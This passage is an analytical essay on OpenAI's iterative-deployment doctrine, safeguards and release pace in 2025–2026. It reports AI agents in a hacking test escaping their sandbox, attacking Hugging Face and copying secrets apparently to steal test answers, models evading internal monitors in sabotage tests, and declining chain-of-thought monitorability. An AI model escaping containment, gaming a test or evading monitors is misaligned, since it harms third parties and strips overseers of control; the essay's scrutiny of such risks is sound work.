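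OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, having judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers at first. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but by the rule of three, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3% if OpenAI ran 100 such tests.

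OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told the model to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors.

If "low stakes" describes what a model could do, then the low-stakes period had ended by September 2026 at the latest. The framework warns that capabilities like Astra's "could lead to catastrophe from unilateral actors". OpenAI can reply that the stakes of *releasing* Astra were still low because the safeguards worked. That may be true, but OpenAI's argument now relies on the strength of its safeguards, whereas in 2025 it could point to the weakness of its models. When OpenAI released Astra, it had no earlier Critical model to learn from, and one clean release leaves an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate.

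### The Hugging Face incident

By then OpenAI had already suffered a serious failure. In July 2026 it was testing several models' hacking ability with exercises in a sealed-off part of its network. The models broke out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol took part. No human had told the models to attack anyone outside the test.

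About 700 agents joined in, according to Mission Local. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and copied four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

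The stakes look low when judged by actual harm. No deaths or injuries are on record, and nothing suggests losses close to a billion dollars. A California official told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" at which developers must report a safety incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that OpenAI disclosed the incident although the law didn't require it, and later asked the state to tighten the law.

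The expected harm was greater than the actual harm. Hundreds of agents had extensive access to Hugging Face, whose systems many other developers rely on, and OpenAI did not know they were there. The agents happened to be after the answers to a test, but agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done much more damage. The damage was also limited partly because Hugging Face, according to KQED, detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's testing.

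OpenAI itself judged the incident to be serious. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident", and a week later it said it had found no other activity by its models of comparable severity or scale. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August, says the incident "should never have occurred" and calls it a "warning shot". OpenAI also paused some of its training. This response is consistent with the modest damage, because a warning shot does little harm but shows that much worse is possible. Still, the incident was minor by OpenAI's numerical definitions, even though the company described it as grave.

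### Could anyone have ruled out "low-stakes" beforehand?

A useful definition would have helped OpenAI judge, before the attack, whether a mistake in this test could be serious. The company had published a relevant rating on 9 July, two days before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. In the system card for GPT-5.6, it rated the model below Critical and wrote that in testing the model had been "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". The card didn't cover the research model, which led the attack, so the rating was not exactly wrong. But anyone who relied on the published ratings would have underestimated what OpenAI was running in its laboratory.

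Even after the attack, people disagreed about whether the models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes several outside experts who thought they had. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that "a plain reading" of the framework pointed that way. He also saw how OpenAI could disagree, because the definition requires attacks "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. Whether Hugging Face counts as a "hardened" target is also debatable. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating. It later called Astra its first Critical model, which implied that the model behind the attack had never received that rating.

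OpenAI rates misbehaviour by its coding agents on a separate scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 is for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. The scale rates the kind of behaviour, not the size of the damage, so an agent that deleted some old test files and one that deleted a hospital's records could both get a 3. The GPT-5.6 card reported that the model took level 3 actions more often than its predecessor, but again reported that the absolute rates were low.

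The best evidence that the stakes were high came from the agents' behaviour in the weeks before the attack. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents communicating with each other in ways they weren't supposed to and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. Almost no harm had occurred by then, so they were right if the stakes are measured by actual harm. If they had considered expected harm, they would have asked what agents that could already get around their restrictions might do next.

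OpenAI has since conceded that it should have responded faster to some of these early signals. For the most severe alerts, it no longer treats the stakes as low until someone proves otherwise. Staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

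## What would count as careless or abrupt iteration?

Even if the stakes have risen, a defender can say that OpenAI releases its models carefully and in small steps. In 2023 the company promised "careful iteration", and at its developer conference that November Altman called "gradual iterative deployment" the best way to address AI's safety problems. In *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi complained that the phrase means little on closer inspection. He argued that repeatedly releasing a product with known faults does nothing to fix them. He imagined a drug company using Altman's words to tell people to start taking its unproven drug now, to get a feel for what the world will be like as such drugs improve.

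Mizrahi overstates his case a little, because Altman had explained to Fridman that users find faults which OpenAI then corrects. But the drug comparison is useful. A drug company decides in advance how many people will take the drug in each phase of a trial and what it must show before starting the next. OpenAI has not decided how big a step can be and still count as gradual, or how much checking makes a release careful.

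Whether iteration is careless and whether it is abrupt are separate questions. *Careful* can refer to how much checking comes before a release, and *gradual* to how much more capable each model is than the last. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months, but the model was a big step up from GPT-3.5. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 was a small step, but OpenAI checked it too little.

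People usually call a release careless or abrupt after they know how it turned out. If the April update had passed the same tests and then pleased everyone, hardly anyone would have called it careless. But if defenders of iterative deployment judge care by outcome, "careful release is safe" becomes true by definition, and no bad release can count against it. To avoid this, we have to judge care and step size from facts available on the day of release.

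### Putting a number on "gradual"

Suppose capability doubles every *d* months and a developer releases a new model every *t* months. Each model is then more capable than the last by a factor of:

step size = 2^(t/d)

To use the formula we need a unit of capability. The best-known one comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR gives a model many tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and fits a curve to the results. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which its success rate is 50%.

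According to METR (2026), the longest time horizon of any model in METR's original data doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The doubling time has shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimated it at 3.6 months.

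| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Step size with a release every six months | Release interval that keeps steps at 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 3.3 times | 1.8 | 6 months |
| 4.4 months (early 2025) | 6.6 times | 2.6 | 3.8 months |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 10 times | 3.2 | 3.1 months |

A developer that kept releasing a model every six months would have gone from steps of 1.8 to steps of 3.2. To get back to 1.8, it would have to release a model about every three months, which halves the time people have to adjust to each one. When progress speeds up, a developer can't keep both small steps and long pauses between them. Iterative deployment is supposed to provide both, with steps small enough for lessons to carry over from one model to the next and pauses long enough for society to adapt.

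If a hospital has an adaptation lag of one year and new models are released every three months, it would finish preparing for one model at about the time the fourth one after it arrived, and that model would be roughly ten times as capable. OpenAI could reply, probably rightly, that the hospital doesn't need to start from scratch each time and that four small surprises are easier to deal with than one big one. This is a real advantage of releasing in steps. But capability still grows tenfold in a year, so the finer steps that Altman expects don't give anybody more time to adapt. Slower growth in capability would, because a larger *d* allows both small steps and long pauses between them.

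Longer testing also makes the steps between releases bigger. Suppose OpenAI tested every model for six months, as it did GPT-4, and kept developing the next one at the 2026 rate during testing. By each release, its newest model would be about three times as capable as the one being released. A developer that wants to be gradual therefore has a reason to test quickly. To be both careful and gradual, it would have to slow development while the tests run.

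### How far to trust the number

METR's tasks largely involve software, and a computer can check the answers to most of them. AI developers can train models on such tasks very effectively, so progress on other tasks may be slower. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability but also warned that it may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's newer tests, which require more judgment. In one, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

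Everyday work may also differ from METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed, and the observed horizon grew much more slowly between June and October. If Naam is right, a step of 3.2 on METR's scale could be a much smaller step in office work.

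Equal ratios may also not be equal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost regularly with task length, so the formula should work better for comparing recent models, whose horizons run to many hours, with each other than with models from a few years ago.

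The overall pace is more certain than the size of any one step. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But as of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an example of how uncertain this makes the size of a single step. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, or 2.4 times as long. The 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the increase could have been anything from almost nothing to thirteenfold.

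A small step in general capability can be a big step in one dangerous ability. GPT-6 Astra came out eight weeks after the system card for GPT-5.6. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the formula gives an average step of only about 1.4. But OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity and Astra as Critical. Anyone measuring the steps would need separate figures for the abilities that matter most, as well as a general one.

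### OpenAI's own yardsticks

OpenAI has recently proposed a different unit, *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. Constantin reports that OpenAI calls it its "closest approximation of model IQ". In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for using it to compare models across companies and to set shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's own scores, although they show competitors where the company stands. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists scores, on a logarithmic scale, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

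Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at between 0.68 and 0.70. From 0.76, that is a drop of 0.06 to 0.08, about the same as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) also quotes him as writing that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. This counts against the idea that a step of familiar size brings familiar problems.

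Davidmanheim objects that companies cut text into pieces of different lengths, so their scores per piece aren't comparable. This matters less for judging whether OpenAI's releases are gradual, if OpenAI scores all its models the same way. A more serious problem is that perplexity doesn't capture everything that makes a model more capable. Training a model to reason step by step, for example, doesn't improve its score. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, with perplexity held constant, models anyone can download still improve about half as fast as the best of them. Two successive releases could therefore have the same perplexity and very different abilities.

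Neither unit helps much until OpenAI says how big a step would be too big. The Preparedness Framework contains one such number, in its section on AI self-improvement. A model counts as Critical if it causes a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and this pace lasts for several months. The framework's halt on development would then apply.

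This limit is definite but loose. With METR's 2024 doubling time of 185 days as the baseline, progress at five times that speed means doubling every 37 days. If a developer released a model every six months, each model's time horizon would then be about 30 times that of the one before. The November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months is only about 1.7 times the 2024 speed. The conversion is rough, because the framework is based on model generations rather than time horizons, but it suggests that OpenAI's releases could become far more abrupt than they are now before this rule applied.

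### What care looks like from outside

Outsiders can see or ask about some signs of how careful OpenAI is, though they can't see how carefully its staff think. These signs include how long testers had, whether anyone outside the company took part, whether OpenAI published the results before releasing the model, and whether testing has ever stopped a release.

The best-known evidence on testing time is a Financial Times report of 11 April 2025. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises the reported change as a cut from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and said that testing had also become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months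 for GPT-4, and quotes one who called this "reckless".

When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the new version of the Preparedness Framework, which the company had published four days after the story. In it, OpenAI says it can now develop and release better models more often than ever, and so needs automated tests that keep up, with occasional "deep dives" by human experts to check those tests.

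This answer is reasonable but incomplete. An automated test that takes an hour may find more than a person would in a week, so a shorter testing period doesn't prove carelessness. But nine days after publishing the framework, OpenAI began rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which had passed its standard tests even though some of its human testers had doubts. Such impressions take time to gather, and a developer loses them first when it shortens testing to a few days.

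The framework's promises about outside access and publication are weaker than they first appear. OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". It promises to publish results for "major deployments". Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report the day before the framework's publication made the news, and said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Because OpenAI decides which releases its promises cover, it could keep each of them and still release a model that nobody outside had tested or read about.

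OpenAI's practice in 2026 looks more careful. Almost four weeks before releasing Astra, the company warned that the model might be Critical and promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also shifting resources towards safety.

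These measures were expensive, so they are better evidence of care than a statement of values. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. In September it also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, so testing can now stop a launch. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same month, says that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. But OpenAI describes full safety cases, like those required in aviation, as a goal.

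It's less clear that OpenAI followed its written rule to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards. In August OpenAI paused only those activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It could reasonably argue that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating, or that writing the new requirements satisfied the rule. The rule is therefore open to interpretation, even though "halt" seemed to be one of the few unambiguous words in the framework.

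### Can a standard that moves with competitors be broken?

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements because of what a rival does. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it sets itself three conditions:

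- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Critics quoted by Goldman and Kahn thought this invited a race to the bottom. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the race was speeding up. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that nothing it says about safety is "carved in stone". Steven Adler objected to a different change, the end of required safety tests for fine-tuned models. He wrote that OpenAI was quietly reducing its commitments, though he was happy overall that it had updated the framework.

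OpenAI has a serious argument that a release should be judged by how much risk it adds to the world. If anyone can already use a rival's model to attack hospitals, withholding a better-protected model prevents few attacks and may leave customers with the rival's less protected one.

A standard that changes can still be broken if it changes according to a rule, as drivers can break a speed limit that drops when it rains. OpenAI would clearly break its rule if it weakened its safeguards without saying so, or made them weaker than the rival's. The condition about overall risk is harder to break, because OpenAI assesses that risk itself. A company could also find that each of ten small reductions made no meaningful difference and still end up with much weaker safeguards.

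The bigger weakness is that the rule has no fixed minimum. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100 and OpenAI normally required 90, the condition about rivals would let OpenAI go down to 61 after a rival released a comparable model at 60, and to 31 after a release at 30. The least careful developer with a strong enough model would then set OpenAI's limit, unless OpenAI's own assessment of the overall risk kept it from going that low. A fixed minimum of, say, 50 would solve this. OpenAI could still lower its safeguards in response to rivals, but everyone would know in advance that a release below 50 would be careless, whatever rivals had done.

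Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without any announcement. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, the OpenAI leaders who recommend whether safeguards are sufficient, is supposed to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" as part of its ordinary work, and none of the three conditions applies when it does. If the group found weaker safeguards sufficient because rivals had already raised the baseline, OpenAI would not have lowered its written standard, and outsiders could not point to a breach.

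Altman and Brockman want shared limits partly so that cautious developers don't fall behind, and they said OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A shared limit could provide the missing minimum standard, because it would also bind rivals. Until one exists, a release that OpenAI would have called careless in April 2025 could later pass as careful because another company had done worse.

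## What else must be true for failures to surface early and be corrected?

Suppose OpenAI settled every term examined so far, with a maximum step size, a correction lag in days and a number of deaths at which the stakes count as high. It still couldn't predict that the next model's dangerous failures will surface early and that it will correct them. That prediction needs further assumptions, some of which OpenAI states and some of which it only implies:

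1. AI progress is continuous, so each system is enough like the one before it to learn from.
2. Dangerous failures show themselves when people use the system.
3. The developer can undo them.
4. Lessons from one system carry over to the next, which is also claim 4 of the doctrine.
5. The developer will act on what it learns even when that costs money.
6. Holding back would not be safer, because others would release similar systems anyway or because a larger jump would follow.

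If items 1 to 5 were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. They aren't independent, since lessons carry over more easily if progress is continuous, so the true figure could be higher. But as Duhem's point about auxiliary assumptions implies, when a prediction fails, OpenAI can blame any one of the six and keep the core claim, so each one needs its own test.

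### Continuous does not mean slow

OpenAI is most open about the continuity assumption. In its 2025 text, OpenAI says it now expects a "continuous" world, in which studying one system helps make the next one safe. It contrasts this with a "discontinuous" world, in which a developer can only practise for AGI by treating today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objects to the word itself. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and the piece gives one researcher's view rather than the institute's. Forecasters usually call progress continuous if each new observation fits the trend in the earlier data. Such a trend can be extremely steep. If capability doubles every *d* months and a feedback loop takes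 *T* months to close, capability grows during one loop by a factor of:

2^(T/d)

OpenAI's argument depends on capability growing little in the time it takes to find and correct a failure, but OpenAI gave no figure for that growth. If that takes six months, capability grows 1.8-fold when it doubles every seven months and 64-fold when it doubles every month. Growth is continuous in both cases, but in the second OpenAI would be applying its lessons to a very different system.

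The MIRI piece also accuses OpenAI of doublespeak for calling progress manageable while predicting centuries of change within a few years. This is a little unfair. OpenAI wrote that the world after AGI will probably differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, but it expected this transformation to *start* within a few years and didn't say how long it would take.

Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that OpenAI's releases affect how continuous AI progress is. In early 2023 Altman showed him a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, and Soares later published his comments alongside the draft and final wording. He expects sharp changes that have little to do with how a company deploys its models. OpenAI can control how gradually it releases new abilities to the public, but not how suddenly they appear in training.

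His comparison also shows how the text became vaguer. In the draft, Altman wrote that deploying weaker systems would help "avoid" situations in which developers have one chance to get things right. Soares replied that it would not help with the ones he expected, and Altman changed the word to "minimize" in the published text. A single such situation would contradict the draft, but hardly anything could contradict the published version unless OpenAI also estimated how many would otherwise have arisen. Soares also said he couldn't quite understand the sentence about when OpenAI would change its plans and asked for more detail, and Altman added three words, "around continuous deployment".

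In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that iterative deployment was the right strategy for the models of the time, but he worried about phase changes, points at which precautions that used to work stop working. These can occur even while capability rises smoothly. For example, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning works until the model can do the dangerous part without writing anything down. He expected safety methods to fail at about the time failure becomes most dangerous, because greater capability causes both.

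OpenAI's leaders have begun to write about jumps in capabilities. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, expected the systems of the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude". Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, cited "the recent jump in capabilities" to explain why OpenAI now supported some Californian AI bills that it had not endorsed before. Neither wrote that progress had become discontinuous, and "jump" can simply mean a large step. But this ambiguity makes it easy for a defender to call a surprise an exception to a smooth trend, and for a critic to call the same surprise a jump that the apparent trend had obscured.

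OpenAI could test continuity separately with forecasts. Before each release, it could use its earlier models' scores on a test of some dangerous ability to predict the new model's score, giving a range it is 80% confident in. Over ten releases, about two scores should fall outside their ranges. If six did, bad luck would be a poor explanation, because six or more misses would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

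### Will dangerous failures show themselves?

OpenAI implies that failures will surface early and be corrected when it writes that iterative deployment "helps us understand threats from real world use". In the same text, it says that it also looks for dangerous behaviour in secure environments before it causes harm.

The Hugging Face attack happened during that kind of testing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full hacking ability. A developer can therefore discover a very dangerous failure without releasing the model, which weakens the argument for release. The argument for holding back is also weaker, because an unreleased model can still do harm outside the laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sees this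 as a wider trend and warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

Someone also has to be looking for failures. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had not monitored every training run and other activity in which models used tools, and had concentrated on those it considered most dangerous.

More worryingly, a capable model might behave well because it is being watched. OpenAI's main defence is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Pachocki reported that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing it out. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026)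 that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected.

OpenAI relies on several layers of defence, all of which would have to fail before an incident could happen. The layers help less if they tend to fail together. Suppose that safety training has failed and four further layers would each miss the problem one time in ten. If the layers are independent, all four miss it once in 10,000 cases. Mowshowitz thinks that the skills that get a model past one layer mostly get it past the others, so the four together may protect only about as well as one, missing the problem about one time in ten.

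If a hidden failure eventually does damage, OpenAI can blame the monitoring and promise to improve it, without giving up the idea that dangerous failures generally show themselves. To test that idea, one team could train models to conceal known dangerous flaws, then give them to colleagues who don't know what the flaws are. The share of flaws the colleagues find by a deadline would directly measure how often hidden flaws are found in time. That figure could be too high, because flaws that people design may be easier to find than ones that arise in training.

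### Stopping a model and undoing the harm

Learning from mistakes is an attractive strategy only if people can recover from them. OpenAI never says that they always can, and its 2025 text puts "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" at the far end of the range of possible harms. Mowshowitz argues that if a developer is very uncertain whether a deployment is safe, deploying anyway is a strange way to "embrace" the uncertainty, especially when the developer can't undo it.

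Whether a company can take back a deployment depends on the kind of release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, copies spread out of its control. Mowshowitz therefore thinks that closed deployment can responsibly be much more aggressive than open deployment. For him, the point of releasing in steps is to find out whether a model is harmless "while still being able to turn the damn thing off". He also rejects the idea that OpenAI was merely foolish to hold back GPT-2. Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, also gives a different account of that episode than OpenAI does.

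OpenAI described the safeguards for its own research in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), they include a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system also halts work automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. The 35-second limit is easier to check than most of OpenAI's safety statements, because an auditor could order a stop without warning and time it.

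But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor gives the order, and in July OpenAI took days to connect the intrusion at Hugging Face with its own tests. Stopping a model also doesn't retrieve the passwords it has copied. Some effects of a release have nothing to do with the model's behaviour. Mowshowitz regards ChatGPT mainly as the event that started a race in AI, by bringing in a great deal of money and attention. That race would have continued even if OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT in 2023.

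OpenAI already requires safeguards in advance against irremediable harms. This rule is sensible, but if a mistake turns out to be permanent, a defender of iterative deployment can dismiss it as a harm that iteration was never meant to handle. To keep such mistakes from being excluded as evidence, OpenAI would need to classify harms as reparable or irreparable before they happen. It could then publish how many of the harms it had classified as reparable it had in fact repaired.

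### How far do lessons carry over?

OpenAI has been fairly cautious here. In 2025 it called insights from earlier models "not definitive" and warned against assuming that current training methods will produce well-behaved models by default. In September 2026 it said the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes it hard to prove that AI is as safe as aviation or nuclear power. Pachocki went further, writing that nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalisation, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations.

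He gave the example of the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents kept to a rule against tricking people into giving them access but ignored other limits that followed from the values they had learned elsewhere. Only one of these lessons carried over, even though the models and the task were the same, and OpenAI could not have used any theory to predict which one it would be.

There is good evidence that many lessons carry over. Pachocki cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and was essential to the first AI assistants. He also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The MIRI piece replies that OpenAI itself said in 2023 that its techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because people can't reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are. This is a weaker objection to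 OpenAI's experiments with AI-written critiques, in which one model points out flaws in another's work, because OpenAI was developing them to help people supervise work they would struggle to judge alone. The experiments address the supervision problem, though they don't show that critiques will solve it for superintelligence.

An exchange on the forum LessWrong led to a more direct defence. OpenAI had started a blog for its alignment research and written there that it was studying how to develop AI capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A reader objected that a safety team ought to be finding out whether this can be done safely at all. An OpenAI safety researcher replied by separating two questions:

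- Is this particular path to self-improving AI on track to be safe, judging by what we have seen so far?
- Is there any version of self-improving AI that would be safe?

The researcher thought that experiments could answer the first question, and that answering it for one path was the best way to gather evidence on the second. OpenAI could measure safety problems along the way and try to fix them. If the fixes didn't seem to be working, it could keep collecting and presenting evidence of that. The researcher called this iterative deployment applied inside the company. He or she conceded that it carries more risk than settling the matter in advance, but considered it more tractable.

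This is a better answer than OpenAI gave in 2023 or 2025, because it identifies failed fixes as evidence against the plan. It doesn't specify how many fixes would have to fail. It also assumes that the failures will be visible before the last dangerous step, and that somebody with authority will act on the evidence. If a fix appeared to work on every model up to the one that mattered, this method would give no warning.

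OpenAI could measure how well lessons carry over by applying an old fix to a new model and comparing its effect in the two models. Suppose a training method cut some dangerous behaviour from 10% of tests to 2% in one model, a reduction of 80%. If it cuts the same behaviour from 8% to 6% in the next model, a reduction of 25%, the method has kept about a third of its effect. The comparison requires a version of the new model without the fix, which only OpenAI can make. If the percentage reduction kept shrinking from model to model, that would be a warning even if each new model still looked safer than the last.

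### Will the developer act when it costs money?

Lehane promised that OpenAI will slow or stop when it can't make a system safe enough, "as we have done before". In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) compared an earlier version of this promise to an imaginary statement from ExxonMobil, which pledges to do everything environmentalists want as soon as climate change becomes a real threat, and meanwhile keeps pumping oil. There will never be a single day when climate change clearly becomes a real threat.

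Alexander found the promise more believable from OpenAI than it would be from an oil company, because every bit of warming does harm, while AI might be harmless until it reaches a certain level. He still wanted OpenAI to name that level in advance, as an oil company might commit to changing course at 1.5 degrees of warming. OpenAI likewise promises in its charter to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to AGI, and he asked how close the rival must be and who decides whether it is careful.

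OpenAI has since accepted real losses, writing that its new security requirements in August 2026 had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This counts in its favour, although it acted after a public attack on another company, when doing nothing would also have harmed OpenAI.

We can't tell from most of OpenAI's releases whether it would put safety first, because the company earns money from them and also believes they make AI safer. Mowshowitz suspects that iterative deployment is mainly a business decision that happens to be good for safety at the moment. We can learn what OpenAI would put first only from cases in which profit and safety conflict, and the public knows of few. OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts, but shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. It may have become more careful in between, or the problem with Astra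 may have been worse.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, leadership can approve or reject the recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outsiders could learn more if OpenAI published how often the group recommended delay or stronger safeguards and how often leadership rejected those recommendations. Without such a record, people can always attribute a bad release to one poor decision, and OpenAI can keep making its general promise.

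### Would holding back be worse?

The idea that others would release similar systems anyway is partly testable. AISI compared leading models on hacking and found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. So a developer that withholds a new hacking ability can't keep it out of circulation for long, but it might give defenders several months. Defenders have patched important software in less time than that.

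The gap could be longer if the leading companies stopped releasing models. AISI measured it while they were releasing them, and rivals can learn from those releases, for example by training on a released model's answers. A fairer test would compare how long rivals take to match an ability its inventor released with how long they take to match one its inventor kept private.

The other half of the assumption, that a larger jump would follow, is harder to test. Alexander began with a literal version of gradual release, in which OpenAI would release one model, wait until society had fully adapted and researchers had learned everything they could, and only then release the next. Instead, ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4 were all due within a few months. Under Alexander's version, the second model might never come out, because society may never fully adapt to anything. But he was right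 that a developer has many options between his version and OpenAI's.

He then reconstructed three arguments for moving quickly now. They were guesses about OpenAI's reasoning, since he hadn't asked the company:

- Researchers learn more from advanced AI than from primitive AI, so careful developers should keep their lead over careless ones and spend it later, when it buys more useful research time.
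- If researchers find the easy improvements in algorithms now, later progress will depend on building more computers, which is slow and hard to hide. If they don't, a clever AI might find those improvements itself and improve very suddenly.
- A frightening accident would make the world take AI seriously, and it would be better to have it five years before the real danger than five months before.

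All three arguments trade time now for time later. If moving quickly costs *b* months now and gains *s* months later, each later month is worth *w* times as much as one now, and the plan works with probability *p*, then the trade is worthwhile when:

p × w × s > b

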